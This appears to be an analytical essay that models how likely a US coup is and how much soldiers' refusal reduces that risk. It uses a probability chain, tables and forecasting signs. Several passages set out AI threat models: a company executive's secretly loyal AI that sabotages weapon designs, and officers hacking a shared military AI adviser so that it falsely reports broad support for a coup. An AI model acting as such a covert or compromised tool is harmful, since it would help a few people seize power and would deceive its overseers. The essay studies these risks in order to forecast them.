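In an open coup, a president or a group of officers takes or keeps power by force, for example by surrounding Congress before it can certify an election. Refusal is most likely to work against this kind of power seizure, but soldiers may have to do more than stay out of it. On AXRP, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want to be on the winning side and avoid killing one another. Plotters therefore try to convince the whole military that they have already won. They capture radio stations, announce that the generals support them, and rely on nobody objecting to make the claim believable. In Davidson's example, a tenth of the military succeeds because the rest are unsure what their comrades think and do nothing. To stop such a coup, some soldiers have to oppose it openly, or the plotters have to expect that they will.

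A president can also take power gradually by abusing lawful powers. Davidson's examples are Venezuela and Hungary, where elected leaders removed the checks on their power over several years. A president might fill the courts with loyalists, threaten broadcasters with lawsuits and prosecute opponents selectively. AI would make this easier, and Davidson thinks today's systems could already do much of the surveillance. Few of these steps require orders to soldiers, and the orders that soldiers do receive may be lawful. Refusal could still matter if the president loses an election and needs force to stay in office.

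The third route is seizure by people outside government, such as a company executive whose secretly loyal AI helps design the army's weapons. Soldiers would have no order to refuse, but they could still stop him by finding the flaw in the design or fighting the machines. Davidson sees some hope because the plan would be difficult to carry out. The military would use hundreds of AI systems in different equipment, contractors might review the designs, and security staff would already be looking for foreign sabotage. But people outside government may not need weapons at all. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future in which elections continue while a handful of rich people decide foreign policy and shape what voters believe.

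### A chain of probabilities

A simple model of an open coup uses four probabilities:

- *a* is the chance that someone attempts one in the next 30 years.
- *f* is the chance that courts and governors fail to stop the attempt.
- *h* is the chance that the attempt needs human troops.
- *r* is the chance that too few of those troops refuse.

If the attempt doesn't need troops, refusal can't stop it, so

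chance of a successful coup = a × f × (h × r + 1 − h)

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 10%, *f* is 30%, *h* is 95% and *r* is 20%. The chance of a successful coup is then 0.10 × 0.30 × (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05), or about 0.7%. If soldiers never refused, it would be 3%, so refusal removes 76% of the risk. That share equals *h* × (1 − *r*), so it doesn't depend on how likely an attempt is or how well the courts work.

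The model treats the safeguards as independent, but one person appoints many of the people who run them. With the Senate's consent, the president appoints the defense secretary, the top generals and federal judges. Suppose that in a quarter of attempts he has first filled the important posts with loyalists. In 75% of those cases courts and governors fail, and in 65% too few soldiers refuse. In the other cases the figures are 15% and 5%. The averages are still 30% and 20%, but the model's results change.

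| Chance that the attempt needs troops | Risk if safeguards are independent | Share removed by refusal | Risk if safeguards fail together | Share removed by refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.7% | 76% | 1.4% | 55% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 40% | 2.1% | 29% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 8% | 2.8% | 6% |

In the first row, the risk almost doubles, although neither safeguard is weaker on average, because the attempts that get past the courts are mostly those in which the soldiers will also comply. In the last row, the link between the two safeguards hardly matters because refusal was removing little of the risk.

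The safeguards are less closely linked in the United States than in many countries. Presidents do not appoint governors, and federal judges keep their jobs after ruling against the president who appointed them, as Karin Immergut did over the National Guard deployment to Portland.

The model also assumes that attempts are equally likely regardless of how many troops they need. That is probably wrong, because Forethought suggests that many leaders would seize power only if they found an easy opportunity. If *h* fell to 10% and this doubled the chance of an attempt to 20%, the risk would be 5.5%, more than seven times the original figure. Much of the value of refusal may therefore come from deterring coup attempts.

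A forecast that covers every kind of power seizure should give military refusal less weight than a forecast of open coups alone. Suppose that, before counting refusal, open coups make up 20% of the total risk, gradual abuse 50% and seizure by outsiders 30%. If refusal would stop 76% of open coups, 10% of gradual abuse and no seizures by outsiders, it would reduce the total risk by only about 20%.

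### Reasons for a high weight

Nobody has ever taken over the federal government by force, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the risk is tiny. Applied to the 237 years since 1789, Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of an 11% chance of a coup in the next 30 years. The rule starts by assuming that every possible annual rate is equally likely, and the rarity of coups in other mature democracies justifies a much lower figure. But no president has ordered American soldiers to help with a coup, so the record doesn't show how they would respond. A local coup did succeed in 1898, when armed white supremacists overthrew the elected government of Wilmington, North Carolina, and militia units joined in the violence.

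Soldiers' professional norms are better evidence, partly because they reinforce one another. Each soldier expects the others to stay loyal to the Constitution and to arrest anyone who doesn't, so joining a coup looks foolish as well as wrong. AI could weaken this expectation even before it replaces any soldiers. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of the military relies on the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support. In the model, this raises *r* while *h* stays at 100%.

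The force is also too large and dispersed for a small group to control easily. Such a group could seize the capital, but it would then have to govern the rest of the country. Davidson mentioned a coup in Ghana whose leaders handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied. He expects sufficiently powerful AI could replace people who won't cooperate, but that would mean automating much of the economy as well as the army.

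### Reasons for a low weight

The Los Angeles deployment showed that troops will carry out an order of doubtful legality when government lawyers approve it. A president could use a series of such orders to make himself hard to remove. But an attempt to stay in power illegally is hard to disguise forever, because a president's term ends at noon on 20 January and he cannot extend it by invoking the Insurrection Act. Soldiers who would trust his lawyers on the legality of a roadblock may not believe them if they claim his term hasn't ended. The date is a less useful guide if two candidates both claim to have won and Congress has not settled the dispute.

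A president can also choose units that are likely to comply. This works well for clearing one public square but less well for a coup, because the other units still have weapons and he has to be confident that they will stay in their barracks.

Dismissing generals may help a president deter the others from objecting. One tactic in Singh's book is to gather the senior officers, announce that all of them support the coup, and wait for someone to object. Generals who have seen colleagues lose their jobs for less may hesitate, and a few minutes of silence could decide the outcome. But a new general still has to command officers and soldiers whom the president did not choose, some of whom may resent the dismissals.

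Automation is the best reason to give military refusal little weight in long-run forecasts, but it is a weaker reason for now because machines cannot yet do most of what soldiers do in a city. Davidson told the Future of Life Institute that if a coup relied on more limited robots, the existing military might take back control. He thought such a coup would probably also need some source of legitimacy, such as a president who supported it and pressed the military not to intervene.

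The weight should therefore depend on the period a forecast covers. An open coup in the next five years would probably need human troops, so forecasts for that period should give refusal a high weight, perhaps enough to cut the risk that remains after the courts by more than half. A 30-year forecast should give it much less, unless Congress or the Pentagon limits what military AI may do. Very fast AI progress would make refusal less important sooner. Davidson took the five-year risk seriously only because AI might soon automate AI research and so speed up everything else.

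### Signs that should change an estimate

| Part of the model | Signs that should raise the estimate | Signs that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | A president refuses to say he will leave office if he loses | Losing candidates concede and power changes hands on time |
| Courts and governors | Officials ignore a final court order against a deployment | Congress puts a time limit on Insurrection Act deployments |
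| Need for troops | Agencies buy armed autonomous weapons for use at home | Orders to such weapons need approval from several officials |
| Refusal | The Pentagon punishes officers who ask for legal review | Congress protects soldiers who refuse on reasonable grounds |

Other signs matter more for seizure by outsiders. Davidson would watch how far the leading AI company is ahead of its rivals, and how much Congress and the courts know about the use of AI that can design weapons. A wide lead and little disclosure should raise the estimated risk of such a seizure, even if soldiers are as loyal to the Constitution as ever. So should a military decision to rely on one supplier for most of its AI.

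An invocation of the Insurrection Act is not by itself strong evidence of an attempted power seizure. A president might use the Act to send troops to a riot at a governor's request, as Congress intended, or to keep legislators from meeting, which may be a coup attempt. Forecasts of an invocation also swing widely. In November 2025, a Metaculus page by the user jack.andolina (2025) showed a 60% chance of one in 2025 or 2026, from only 19 forecasters. By the following June, Metaculus showed 25%. Good Judgment Open's *Will the US president invoke the Insurrection Act before 20 May 2026?* (2026) at one point showed 34%, down nearly 14 percentage points in a week, and the deadline passed without an invocation.

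Metaculus also combines many such questions into an index of threats to American democracy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, forecasters' expected level for 2027 and 2028 fell from 47% in late 2025 to 39%. These levels are not probabilities of a dictatorship. The index is less sensitive to any one event than a single question is, but it depends on which threats its designers chose.

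Forecasters would learn the most about refusal itself from a direct conflict between a president and a court. If judges issued a final order for troops to leave a city and the president ordered the troops to stay, commanders would have to choose publicly which order to obey. If the troops left, forecasters should give refusal more weight, at least as long as the president still needs human troops. If they stayed, forecasters should raise both *f* and *r*, because court orders and military refusal would both have failed through the same decision.
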